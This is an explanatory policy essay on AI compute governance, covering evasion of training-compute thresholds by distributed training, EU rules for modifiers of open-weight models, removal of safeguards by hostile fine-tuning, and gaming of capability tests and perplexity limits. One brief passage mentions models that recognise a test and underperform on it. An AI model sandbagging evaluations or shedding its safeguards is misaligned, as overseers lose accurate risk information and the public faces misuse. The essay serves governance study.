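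They also call a three-year delay "effectively safe", because the leading developers will have better models by then. A model that can help with a cyberattack can still do harm three years later, though defenders may have better tools by then.

Seferis and Fist acknowledge that the method would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a model almost independently, with hardly any data passing between them. It would be even harder to apply if the parts could also be small, because a run split into a hundred jobs attracts less attention than one split into ten. They thought this unlikely for leading models. They relied on experiments from 2023 and 2024 that used models with at most a billion parameters, trained at four sites with eight chips each.

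A more immediate weakness is that companies don't yet share the necessary reports. Ansari writes that cloud records are good enough to monitor computing within a single company but don't cover computing at other providers or on a developer's own premises. Customer checks are limited in the same way, because a customer refused by one provider can go to another, possibly in a different country. The method also adds up each customer's jobs, so it needs checks that reveal who owns the companies behind the accounts. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. Cooperation between the United States, the EU and China would be harder to arrange than any of the technical steps.

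### What it costs to stay below a cluster limit

A developer that owns its chips has no cloud company to report it. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates how much such a developer would have to spend to train a large model on many small clusters, each below the size that requires registration. The size limit comes from a treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in 2025, the strictest proposal Rahman found. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s.

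The costs below cover hardware only. The last column divides the cost by the value of the result.

| Training compute | Rule with this threshold | Hardware cost | Equivalent in well-used compute | Cost per 10²⁴ of well-used compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | Proposed treaty | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.2 million |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $4.8 million |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $180 million |

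"Well-used compute" is the compute needed to train an equally good model in a single cluster, with the best balance of model size and data. A developer that splits training across distant sites needs more compute for two reasons. First, the sites combine their changes to the model less often than chips in one data centre, which can do so after every step. The sites' copies of the model diverge in between, and averaging them wastes some of the work. Second, each site's memory limits the size of the model, so the developer trains a small model on far more data than the model can use well.

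At the highest level, Rahman's figures imply that the chips would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Drift between copies and related losses reduce the useful total to 10²⁶, and the poor balance of model and data reduces it further to 2.1 × 10²⁵, about 8% of the operations performed. The EU and state laws count operations whether or not they are useful, so the developer would cross a legal threshold well before it reached the figure in the first column.

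These losses greatly weaken the case for evading the laws now in force. A developer that spends $31 million on scattered hardware to get round the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP gets a model only as good as one trained in a single cluster with 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It could lawfully train that model in one cluster for less money and stay in the lower tier. The same is true of California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. In Rahman's results, the cheapest system that produces a model equivalent to more than 10²⁵ FLOP costs $441 million. Rahman cautions that the measure undervalues models that are only moderately small for their data, since they are cheaper to run. Even so, a company would have no good reason to spend billions to avoid California's transparency duties and a fine of $1 million.

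The proposed treaty is different because it would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP outright. For $1.6 million, an evader would gain a model that it couldn't lawfully train in any participating country. Rahman's estimate is also most reliable at this level. The largest public training run that used these methods produced Covenant-72B and took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about half the treaty's limit. The model matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, and had 72 times as many parameters as the largest models in the experiments that Seferis and Fist cite.

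The higher estimates extrapolate far beyond the evidence. The EU's threshold is 21 times the compute of the Covenant run, and California's is more than 200 times. Rahman estimated most of the losses from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and at most 16 copies, then extrapolated to as many as 250 times as many copies. Rahman considers it well established that dispersed training can pass the thresholds, but considers the exact figures uncertain, especially above 10²⁶ operations.

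Some of the assumptions favour the evader. Rahman assumes that the evader has tens of trillions of words and word fragments of good training text and that the sites always deliver their updates on time. Rahman also bases the costs on a run of about two years, which would make sense only if a treaty had slowed AI progress for everyone. At today's pace, according to Rahman's formula, a developer whose run would take longer than about four and a half months would do better to wait for newer hardware. Doing the same work in four and a half months would take at least five times as many chips, which puts the EU figure above $150 million. Rahman argues that a six-month run would still exceed the thresholds, but the cheapest systems in the table would not, because they would complete only about a quarter of the work in that time.

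Seferis and Fist's optimism and Rahman's pessimism are easier to reconcile than they seem, because cloud companies can see more than outside observers of the internet. A cloud company can see that a customer's training job is exchanging data with the outside world, which is normally suspicious, while an outside observer sees only encrypted traffic and can't tell what the site is doing. If cloud companies shared reports of such exchanges, it would be much harder to split a run on rented chips, but no harder to split one on chips the developer owns.

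### Registries, memory limits and informants

Rahman uses judgement rather than measurement to rate six possible responses by how well they would work against private groups and against governments, and by how much they would burden everyone else.

| Response | Against private groups | Against governments | Burden on others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
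| Whistleblower rewards | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the first four. A chip registry would record who owns each AI chip and when it is sold or scrapped. The registry suits this problem well because a divided run wastes computing and so needs more chips than an ordinary one. Timing a registered chip's replies to signals from known servers could also show roughly where it is, since a reply can't travel faster than light.

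Current chips don't have the necessary features, and manufacturers can't add them to most chips already sold. Ansari cites an estimate for a related idea, chips that count their own operations, which would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. A registry of owners could start sooner, but its operators would have to find millions of existing chips, including any smuggled ones.

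No cluster limit so far covers memory, so a developer can gain by adding more of it. Rahman proposes that owners also register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This would close a gap like the one Nvidia used with the H20. An evader would then need about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality, and the cost of reaching 10²⁵ would rise by about half. That is a modest deterrent by itself, but more sites mean more employees, landlords and suppliers who might notice something.

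The memory limit may already cover ordinary servers, which Rahman expects it to exempt. A server with eight Nvidia Blackwell chips has up to 1,536 GB of memory (192 GB per chip), and by Rahman's figures for the same chips, it would also exceed the treaty's limit on computing speed. A registry meant for clusters would then cover single machines in offices and universities, unless officials raised the limits, as earlier officials did with MTOPS.

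Paying informants requires no new technology. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their tips, and the Senate has passed a bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman suggests extending the idea to unauthorised training runs. Such rewards would work poorly against a foreign government, whose employees have more to fear and are harder to reach.

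Inspections have a precedent in nuclear arms control, where the United States and Russia carried out 18 a year between 2011 and 2022. An inspector at one site may find evidence of the others. But someone has to suspect a site first, usually because of an informant, a registry or an odd pattern of purchases.

These measures work best against large operations. A company that buys billions of dollars' worth of chips and hires people to run them at thousands of sites will struggle to keep the operation secret. But a purchase of $1.6 million is routine for a university or a medium-sized firm, and a few people could manage the hardware. Enforcing a limit as low as 10²⁴ would therefore depend heavily on the chip registry, which doesn't exist yet.

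## Modified models and removed safeguards

Limits on chips and training runs do nothing about a model that is already published. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and change them. They start with all of the model's abilities because the developer has already paid for the training.

### A limiter made of training

Some of what a model learns in pre-training could help someone build a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Developers add most safeguards later, by fine-tuning the model to refuse dangerous requests. A company that runs a model on its own computers can also filter what users send and receive, but someone who downloads a copy can run it without those filters. The refusals are part of the model's parameters, so they come with the copy, but further training can remove them.

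An open-weight model resembles an e-bike whose controller limits a motor capable of higher speeds. The model still contains the knowledge that its refusals withhold, and an owner who wants it only has to remove the restriction.

Removing a model's safeguards takes very little training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to make open-weight models harder to tamper with, reports that existing safeguards had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. Each step adjusts the model's parameters once, and pre-training a large model takes many thousands of steps.

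### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when someone who changes a model becomes responsible for it, but the European Commission's guidelines do. The Commission uses the term "downstream modifier" for anyone, other than the original developer, who trains a released model further. A downstream modifier becomes the provider of the changed model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

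If a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fallback threshold. This is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original is in the upper tier, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it isn't. The fallback can be much stricter. For a lower-tier model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the normal threshold is 3 × 10²⁴, about 90 times the fallback. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore create duties for those who modify its model.

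The rule uses a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. By the design formula, training a dense model with P parameters on D tokens takes 6PD operations, and training it further on d tokens takes 6Pd. The ratio is d/D, whatever the model's size, so in effect a modifier becomes a provider when it trains the model on more than a third as much data as the original developer did. The Commission wanted to avoid discouraging people from modifying small models. A single fixed threshold would not have discouraged them, since low-compute changes to small models would always fall below it. A fraction gives small models a lower threshold, which the Commission said should not look like a penalty, and keeping the ratio the same for all models addresses that concern.

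A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own changes and the new training data. If the original model is in the upper tier, the modified model is presumed to be in that tier too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet the tier's obligations.

### What the rule can't see

Take a dense model with 250 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens:

6 × (250 × 10⁹) × (20 × 10¹²) = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

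The one-third rule begins at 10²⁵, or about 6.7 trillion tokens of further training. Suppose that removing the safeguards took 300 million tokens. That was the heaviest attack O'Brien and colleagues reported on models they had built to resist tampering, so it is probably far more than an ordinary model would need. The compute would be

6 × (250 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) = 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is 0.0015% of the amount used in the original training and about 1/22,000 of the amount at which the rule begins to apply. A company might reach that threshold by teaching the model a great deal of new chemistry, but it would fall far short if it only stopped the model from refusing questions about nerve agents.

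The guidelines' general test, a significant change in systemic risk, could in principle cover the second company. But the Commission has signalled that it will rarely apply this test. Its Q&A page says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and ties those circumstances to the one-third threshold (European Commission). In the consultation draft of April 2025, the AI Office, which enforces these rules, assumed that no modification by then had significantly changed systemic risk (European Commission (2025)).

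That assumption makes some sense within the Act's scheme, since removing a model's safeguards doesn't change its tier. But the upper tier's duties include reducing the risks, and it is hard to say who has that duty for a copy without safeguards.

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Orrick, finds that neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for modifications below the one-third threshold. Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes it did not make, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name or trademark. Yet modifiers have no duty to tell the original provider about their changes. Orrick advises providers to include reporting duties and audit rights in their licences. A company with fifty business customers can do that, but the publisher of an open-weight model often doesn't know who its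 users are.

A lower-tier developer whose licence restricts modification also loses its open-source exemption from some documentation duties. The Commission does allow proportionate licence terms against dangerous uses, but someone who means to remove the safeguards for a criminal purpose will ignore those terms.

### When the total crosses 10²⁵

In an earlier example, a developer trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, later added 1.5 × 10²⁴, and had to notify the Commission because the total passed 10²⁵. If an unrelated company does the later training instead, it adds 17% of the original compute, well under a third, so the indicative rule doesn't make it a provider. The original developer trained a lower-tier model and hasn't trained it further.

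In this case, the consultation draft would have presumed the modifier to be the provider of an upper-tier model if the combined compute exceeded 10²⁵ and the modifier knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original model's compute. The AI Office explained that otherwise nobody would have assessed the systemic risks, since the original developer had no duty to do so.

The final guidelines contain no such rule in the paragraphs on modifiers. Elsewhere they say that a model's total includes the compute used to produce any existing parameters it incorporates, so the modified model in the example would count as 1.05 × 10²⁵. This suggests that the model belongs in the upper tier, but it does not imply that anyone is its provider. The Commission could still argue that the modification was significant under the general test.

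The gap is narrow because a company that adds less than a third of a model's original training compute can push it past the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold only if the model was trained with between 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. A larger modification makes the company a provider, and the combined total then puts the model in the upper tier. A developer also can't avoid the threshold by hiring a contractor for the last stage of training, since the contractor's work counts as the developer's own.

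The same annex says that a developer does not have to count the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation. Technology's Legal Edge reported the opposite, but seems to have misread the annex. A student model can therefore stay in the lower tier even if its teacher's training took far more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The draft also differed in fixing its one-third lines at about 3 × 10²¹ and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and applying them to developers who changed their own models. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares the two versions, notes that the final line applies only to outsiders. The switch to a fraction of the original model's training compute matters a great deal for the largest models. If a company published a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's training run, an outsider could use 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to change it without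 reaching a third. That amount is 16 times the compute that puts a new model in the upper tier.

### Several modifiers in a row

Suppose three independent companies, one after another, modify the model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, each adding 30% to the compute used to make the version it received.

| Modifier | Compute added (FLOP) | A third of the version received | Total afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
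| First | 0.90 × 10²⁵ | 1.00 × 10²⁵ | 3.90 × 10²⁵ |
| Second | 1.17 × 10²⁵ | 1.30 × 10²⁵ | 5.07 × 10²⁵ |
| Third | 1.52 × 10²⁵ | 1.69 × 10²⁵ | 6.59 × 10²⁵ |

The final model has 2.2 times the training compute of the first, though none of the three companies added more than a third of the compute of the model it received. The guidelines don't define "original model" for a chain like this. If it means the first model, each company can add 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and reaching the same total takes four companies.

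A single company might do something similar in stages. Orrick notes that the guidelines don't specify whether one modifier's successive changes are counted together, and advises companies to keep a running total in case they are. The Commission would have good reason to count them together, because it counts an original developer's compute over the model's whole life. Companies that coordinate would also take a risk, because the guidelines usually treat the coordinator of a joint project as the provider.

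Chains of this size are unlikely to be a problem soon. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the three modifications would cost about $25 million in computing, and the Commission says that few modifications currently reach even the one-third threshold. Removed safeguards are already a problem, and adding up the compute used by every modifier in a chain would not help.

### Judging a model by its changed behaviour

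A regulator could instead compare how the model behaves before and after the change. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) developed two ways to do this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service.

The first gives each model a score in four broad areas of ability and adds up the differences. If one modification raises a score by 0.5 and the next raises it by another 0.5, the model has moved 1.0 from the original. A regulator with a limit of 0.8 could therefore catch successive small changes that each passed on their own. The sums are exact only if successive changes push each score in the same direction.

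The second method is to ask both models the same questions and measure how often their answers match, correcting for chance agreement. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. It depends heavily on which questions are chosen.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first method because general-purpose models are supposed to do many things, and broad scores capture broad changes. The second looks more useful for detecting removed safeguards. A model that has stopped refusing is no better at chemistry or programming, so its ability scores barely change. They acknowledge that a model's capabilities can stay the same while its "propensities (and hence risk)" change, but leave measuring propensities to future work. Comparing the original and modified models' answers to dangerous requests would show the difference. But their agreement measure is built for multiple-choice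 tests, and nobody had tried the version for open answers.

Both methods need a limit on acceptable change, which the study leaves to policymakers. They also cost more than a compute estimate. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest finding cheaper stand-ins by experiment, for instance by measuring how much a given amount of fine-tuning changes the scores. They warn that the relationship between the two would vary with the technique, and that adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one. Some changes, such as storing the parameters at lower precision, use no training compute.

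The Joint Research Centre says that its experts' work informed the Commission's guidelines, which nevertheless kept compute as the indicator for modifications. Another part of the AI Act already assesses modifications without using compute. For AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment, a change is "substantial" if the provider's initial assessment did not foresee it and it either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a system that moves into a higher tier because someone starts using it in a high-risk area. Such a change requires no training. The test doesn't transfer directly to general-purpose models, which have no single intended purpose, but regulators might still be able to ask whether the original developer had foreseen the change and prepared for it.

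### Making the original developer plan for changes

California's vetoed bill SB 1047 took that approach. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million, as well as "covered model derivatives". According to Pistillo and Villalobos, these included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives caused or enabled mass casualties or comparable harm. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model.

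The bill's upper threshold, 30% of 10²⁶, was close to the EU's fraction. The important difference was that the bill made someone responsible for modified models below that threshold. A copy with its safeguards removed counted as a derivative, however little computing the removal took.

This put a heavy burden on developers of open-weight models, who can't supervise what strangers do with them. Opponents argued that no company would publish a powerful model on those terms. In his veto message, Governor Newsom objected more broadly to thresholds based on cost and computation, asking "whether we should evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors." The derivative rule was the part of the bill that depended least on these thresholds, since it covered harmful copies of any size.

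*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, acknowledges that people who modify AI models can make rules for the original developers ineffective. But it warns that these modifiers are so numerous and varied that regulating them directly may be impractical and could stifle innovation. It predicts that governments will need to make original developers reduce the risks of modification, for example by restricting which changes users can make.

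A developer can't restrict changes to a model once it has released the weights, but it can test beforehand what the worst changes would achieve. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at the company trained copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as a well-equipped attacker might. They reported that these copies still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both fields.

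A test like this assumes that the safeguards are already gone, which is right for a model that anyone can download. But the developer evaluates its own model and can test only the methods it knows at the time. Two years later, someone could apply a better training method to the same model file.

The EU has adopted a narrower duty that doesn't depend on compute. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a 2026 amendment to the AI Act prohibits providers from putting an AI system on the EU market without reasonable measures to stop it from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The amendment gave providers until December 2 to comply. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* says the ban covers general-purpose image, video and audio models as well as apps built to produce such material. A company that strips the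 safeguards from such a model and sells the result would break the rule even if removing them took a few minutes of computing. It isn't yet clear whether a safeguard counts as "reasonable" if any user can remove it with further training.

### Safeguards that survive further training

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that hold up when an owner keeps training the model, but early results made them look more durable than they were. Qi and colleagues (2024) re-examined several published defences in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that their durability is very easy to overestimate. A defence that withstands one attack can fail when the attacker changes a few details.

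O'Brien and colleagues tried removing the knowledge instead of adding a refusal, much as an e-bike maker might fit a smaller motor instead of a software speed limit. They filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Those models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood, and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tasks.

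The 300 million tokens of further training that the models resisted are only about 0.06% of the roughly half a trillion used in their original training. The EU's one-third threshold for modifiers is more than 500 times higher, so even one of the best results in this research concerns amounts of training too small for the rule to cover.

Filtering has other limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if it was supplied, for instance through a search tool. The models they tested were also small by current standards. Filtering is better suited to knowledge that few legitimate users need. A developer can't remove the skills used in cyberattacks without making the model worse at ordinary programming, which many customers want it to do.

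### Open release and small modifiers

The simplest way to keep safeguards in place would be to stop publishing model parameters, but that would sacrifice substantial benefits. According to the Act, as cited in the Commission's guidelines, open models support research and innovation and can bring significant economic growth, and publishing the parameters makes a model more transparent. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patient records to another company. Outside researchers can examine the model directly, and much of the work on tamper-resistant safeguards would be impossible without that access.

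The same hospital might fine-tune the model on its own discharge notes. Requiring it to repeat a systemic-risk assessment would make no sense, because the hospital knows little about cyberattacks and has not made one easier. Most modifications are like this, and the one-third rule exempts them all. A much lower compute threshold would burden them without separating them from the harmful ones, since fine-tuning on hospital notes can take as much computing as fine-tuning to remove refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, so a duty triggered by any measurable loss would apply to careless hospitals as well as criminals.

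It seems better to regulate small modifiers only if they distribute a version that lacks protections against a few severe harms, as the new EU ban does for abuse imagery. The original developer of a very capable model would have to test it without its safeguards before publishing it, and keep it closed if it was too dangerous without them. This would delay or prevent some open releases, including some that would have been harmless.

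### Where the e-bike comparison fails

Owners have to remove speed limiters one e-bike at a time. If 100 out of 1,000 owners do so, there are 100 faster bikes on the road, and the other 900 owners are no more dangerous than before. But if one person in 1,000 removes the safeguards from a model and posts the result, the other 999 can download it without knowing how the change was made. A low tampering rate is therefore reassuring for e-bikes, but it is almost no indication of how many people can use a model without safeguards.

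An e-bike maker can also respond after the sale, through the bike's software or its dealers, whereas a downloaded AI model can run without ever connecting to its developer again.

Police can stop a suspicious bicycle and test how fast the motor drives it, but a model running on a private computer gives no outward sign of what its owner has changed. The nearest equivalent to a roadside check would be for public repositories, where people share modified models, to test uploads and delete the dangerous ones. Copies that people have already saved or that they share privately would stay in use.

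## Tiers set by capability tests

Tiers can also be set by testing what a product can do instead of counting what goes into it. For AI models, the case for testing is stronger now because the leading models no longer stand out by training compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations each to train, the threshold in the American state laws. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news account by 机器之心 of an exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI about limits, reports the disclosure.

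A good test measures a model's capability however the developer achieved it, whether by distillation, by making the model larger or by having it write longer answers. But basing tiers on the test gives the developer a new reason to game it.

### Volkswagen's diesel software

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test from clues such as a steering wheel that hardly moved. The cars cleaned their exhaust fully during the test but much less thoroughly on the road. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides in normal driving.

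Engineers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy in 2014 by measuring cars' emissions on public roads with portable instruments. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both passed in the laboratory. A BMW diesel mostly stayed within the limit on the same kind of trip, so the limit was achievable.

The European Union had been preparing an on-road test since 2011, and the scandal sped up its introduction. New models had to pass from September 2017 and all new cars from September 2019. The laboratory limit for diesel cars stayed at 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. On the road, a car could at first emit 2.1 times that limit, and regulators lowered the multiple to 1.43 for new models from 2020.

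Emissions fell a great deal. In 2014 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, reported that 15 diesels built to the 80-milligram standard averaged about seven times the limit on the road. In 2019 the German motoring club ADAC found that diesels approved under the new road test emitted about three-quarters less than the previous generation. The limit hadn't changed, so most of the improvement probably came from testing cars in conditions closer to ordinary use.

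Carmakers could still limit full emissions control to conditions similar to those of the test. Some Volkswagen cars fully cleaned their exhaust only when the outside temperature was between 15 and 33 °C, which excludes much of the year in Germany and Austria. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this, too, was a prohibited defeat device.

It is harder to design an equivalent of the road test for AI models. Regulators want to know what a diesel car emits on an ordinary trip, and a few hours of driving give a fair sample. With a dangerous capability, they want to know the most a determined and skilled user could get out of the model, and millions of ordinary conversations may contain no example of such use.

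### The developers' own tiers

The best-known capability tiers for AI are voluntary. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version defined capability levels and matched each to a set of required safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready.

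In the spring 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, test results set a model's tier. Anthropic could release a model under the ordinary ASL-2 safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Before releasing a model that had passed a threshold, Anthropic had to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place, including stronger protection against theft of the model and filters to stop it from helping with weapons.

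Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8. The policy now centres on published risk reports, in which the company argues that its safeguards are adequate, and puts its notes on the safety levels in an appendix. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical reading of the rewrite, thezvi calls flexibility the policy's fundamental design principle.

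Capability thresholds are still in use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automating AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

OpenAI's levels come from the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model is "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented ones.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
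|---|---|---|
| Capabilities with thresholds | Automated AI research; new biological and chemical weapons | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Who tests | The company, sometimes with outside help | The company, sometimes with outside help |
| Who decides | The company's leadership | The company's leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| What follows | A risk report arguing that safeguards are adequate | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development as well |
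| Outside check | External review of risk reports | Board committee oversees the process; outside review at the company's discretion |

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, the power to request an external review of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers, though Anthropic still chooses the candidates.

The rewrite also changes how a developer might game the policy. When a score automatically triggers expensive safeguards, a developer under commercial pressure has a reason to want a low score. If the developer can argue afterwards that its existing safeguards are enough, it has less reason to manipulate the test and more reason to skew the argument, which is harder for outsiders to check than a score.

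### How hard the testers try

Volkswagen had to deceive its regulators, but a developer of AI models can get a low result honestly by putting little effort into testing. Suppose a model completes a hacking task in 5% of attempts, the attempts are independent, and the higher tier begins at a success rate of 50%. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

| Attempts allowed | Chance of at least one success | Tier |
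|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | Lower |
| 10 | 40% | Lower |
| 14 | 51% | Higher |
| 50 | 92% | Higher |

Two developers can report accurately on the same model and still put it in different tiers if one allows it ten attempts and the other allows fifty. The right number depends on the threat. A hacker can see whether a break-in worked and try again, so fifty attempts may be realistic. Someone making a poison from faulty instructions may not find out which step went wrong, so a lower number may be more realistic.

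Giving a model several attempts is one part of what developers call elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability. Testers can also give the model better instructions, more time, a web browser or extra training on similar tasks. They also have to deal with refusals, because a model that declines every question about pathogens scores zero however much it knows. Wallace and colleagues handled this well in their tests of the gpt-oss models by using copies retrained for the dangerous tasks.

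Careful elicitation takes skilled staff and a lot of computing, so a company in a hurry can skimp on it without intending to game the test. Skimping also makes enforcement difficult. California's SB 53 prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which would cover an invented score, but it would be much harder to use against a company that wrote "we found no evidence that the model can do this" after a week of half-hearted testing.

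A model that recognises a test may also underperform without being told to, so even a thorough test can give a misleadingly low score.

Regulators could require developers to report the attempts, tools and computing power they allowed in a test, so that others can judge the result. A better remedy is to put the burden of proof on the developer, so that an inconclusive test leads to the higher tier. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not established that it had. A weak test then doesn't help the developer, provided someone else decides what counts as conclusive.

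### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure that doesn't depend on elicitation. It describes how uncertain a language model is about the next word in a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as unsure as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely words. To calculate perplexity, testers show the model real text and record the probability it gave to each word that came next. If those probabilities were 1/2, 1/8 and 1/32, their geometric mean is 1/8, and the perplexity is the inverse, 8.

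Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss that developers reduce in pre-training. In practice, they average over tokens, not whole words.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on November 22 that AI developers should use this number to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He published OpenAI's own figures with the essay. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes a passage proposing limits that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. The passage predicts "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2.

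OpenAI measured the figures on its own program code, which is much more predictable than ordinary prose. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. An unreleased OpenAI model from November has a log-perplexity of 0.732. At the recent pace, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later.

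On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, turned the idea into a broader proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

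Perplexity has advantages as a measure of capability. It summarises broad ability in one number, and it keeps falling after models reach full marks on ordinary tests. Developers can also measure it before they begin reinforcement learning, so it can give an early warning.

### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic's chief science officer answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

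The first is that it does not account for reinforcement learning. The table shows the log-perplexity of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index, a single scale built from many tests. The figures come from 机器之心's account. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the same index scores for GPT-4o and o3.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
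|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have a loss of 0.279, but their index scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can easily make a model's perplexity look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z assigns zero probability to any text containing it, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but they would have more trouble with a change to the training objective that the company might have made anyway.

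Such changes could move a developer's score a long way at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low perplexity. The value buyers put on the lost capability (k in the earlier bicycle example) is close to zero. But a company that lowered its results on practical tests would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

The third objection is that a cap on pre-training would push developers towards small base models with very heavy reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this may be more dangerous, because heavy optimisation magnifies any mistake in how the training rewards the model. As evidence, he gives misbehaviour scores for four recent Claude models, which fall from 3.19 for the smallest, Haiku 5.5, to 2.67 for the most capable, Fable 5.2.

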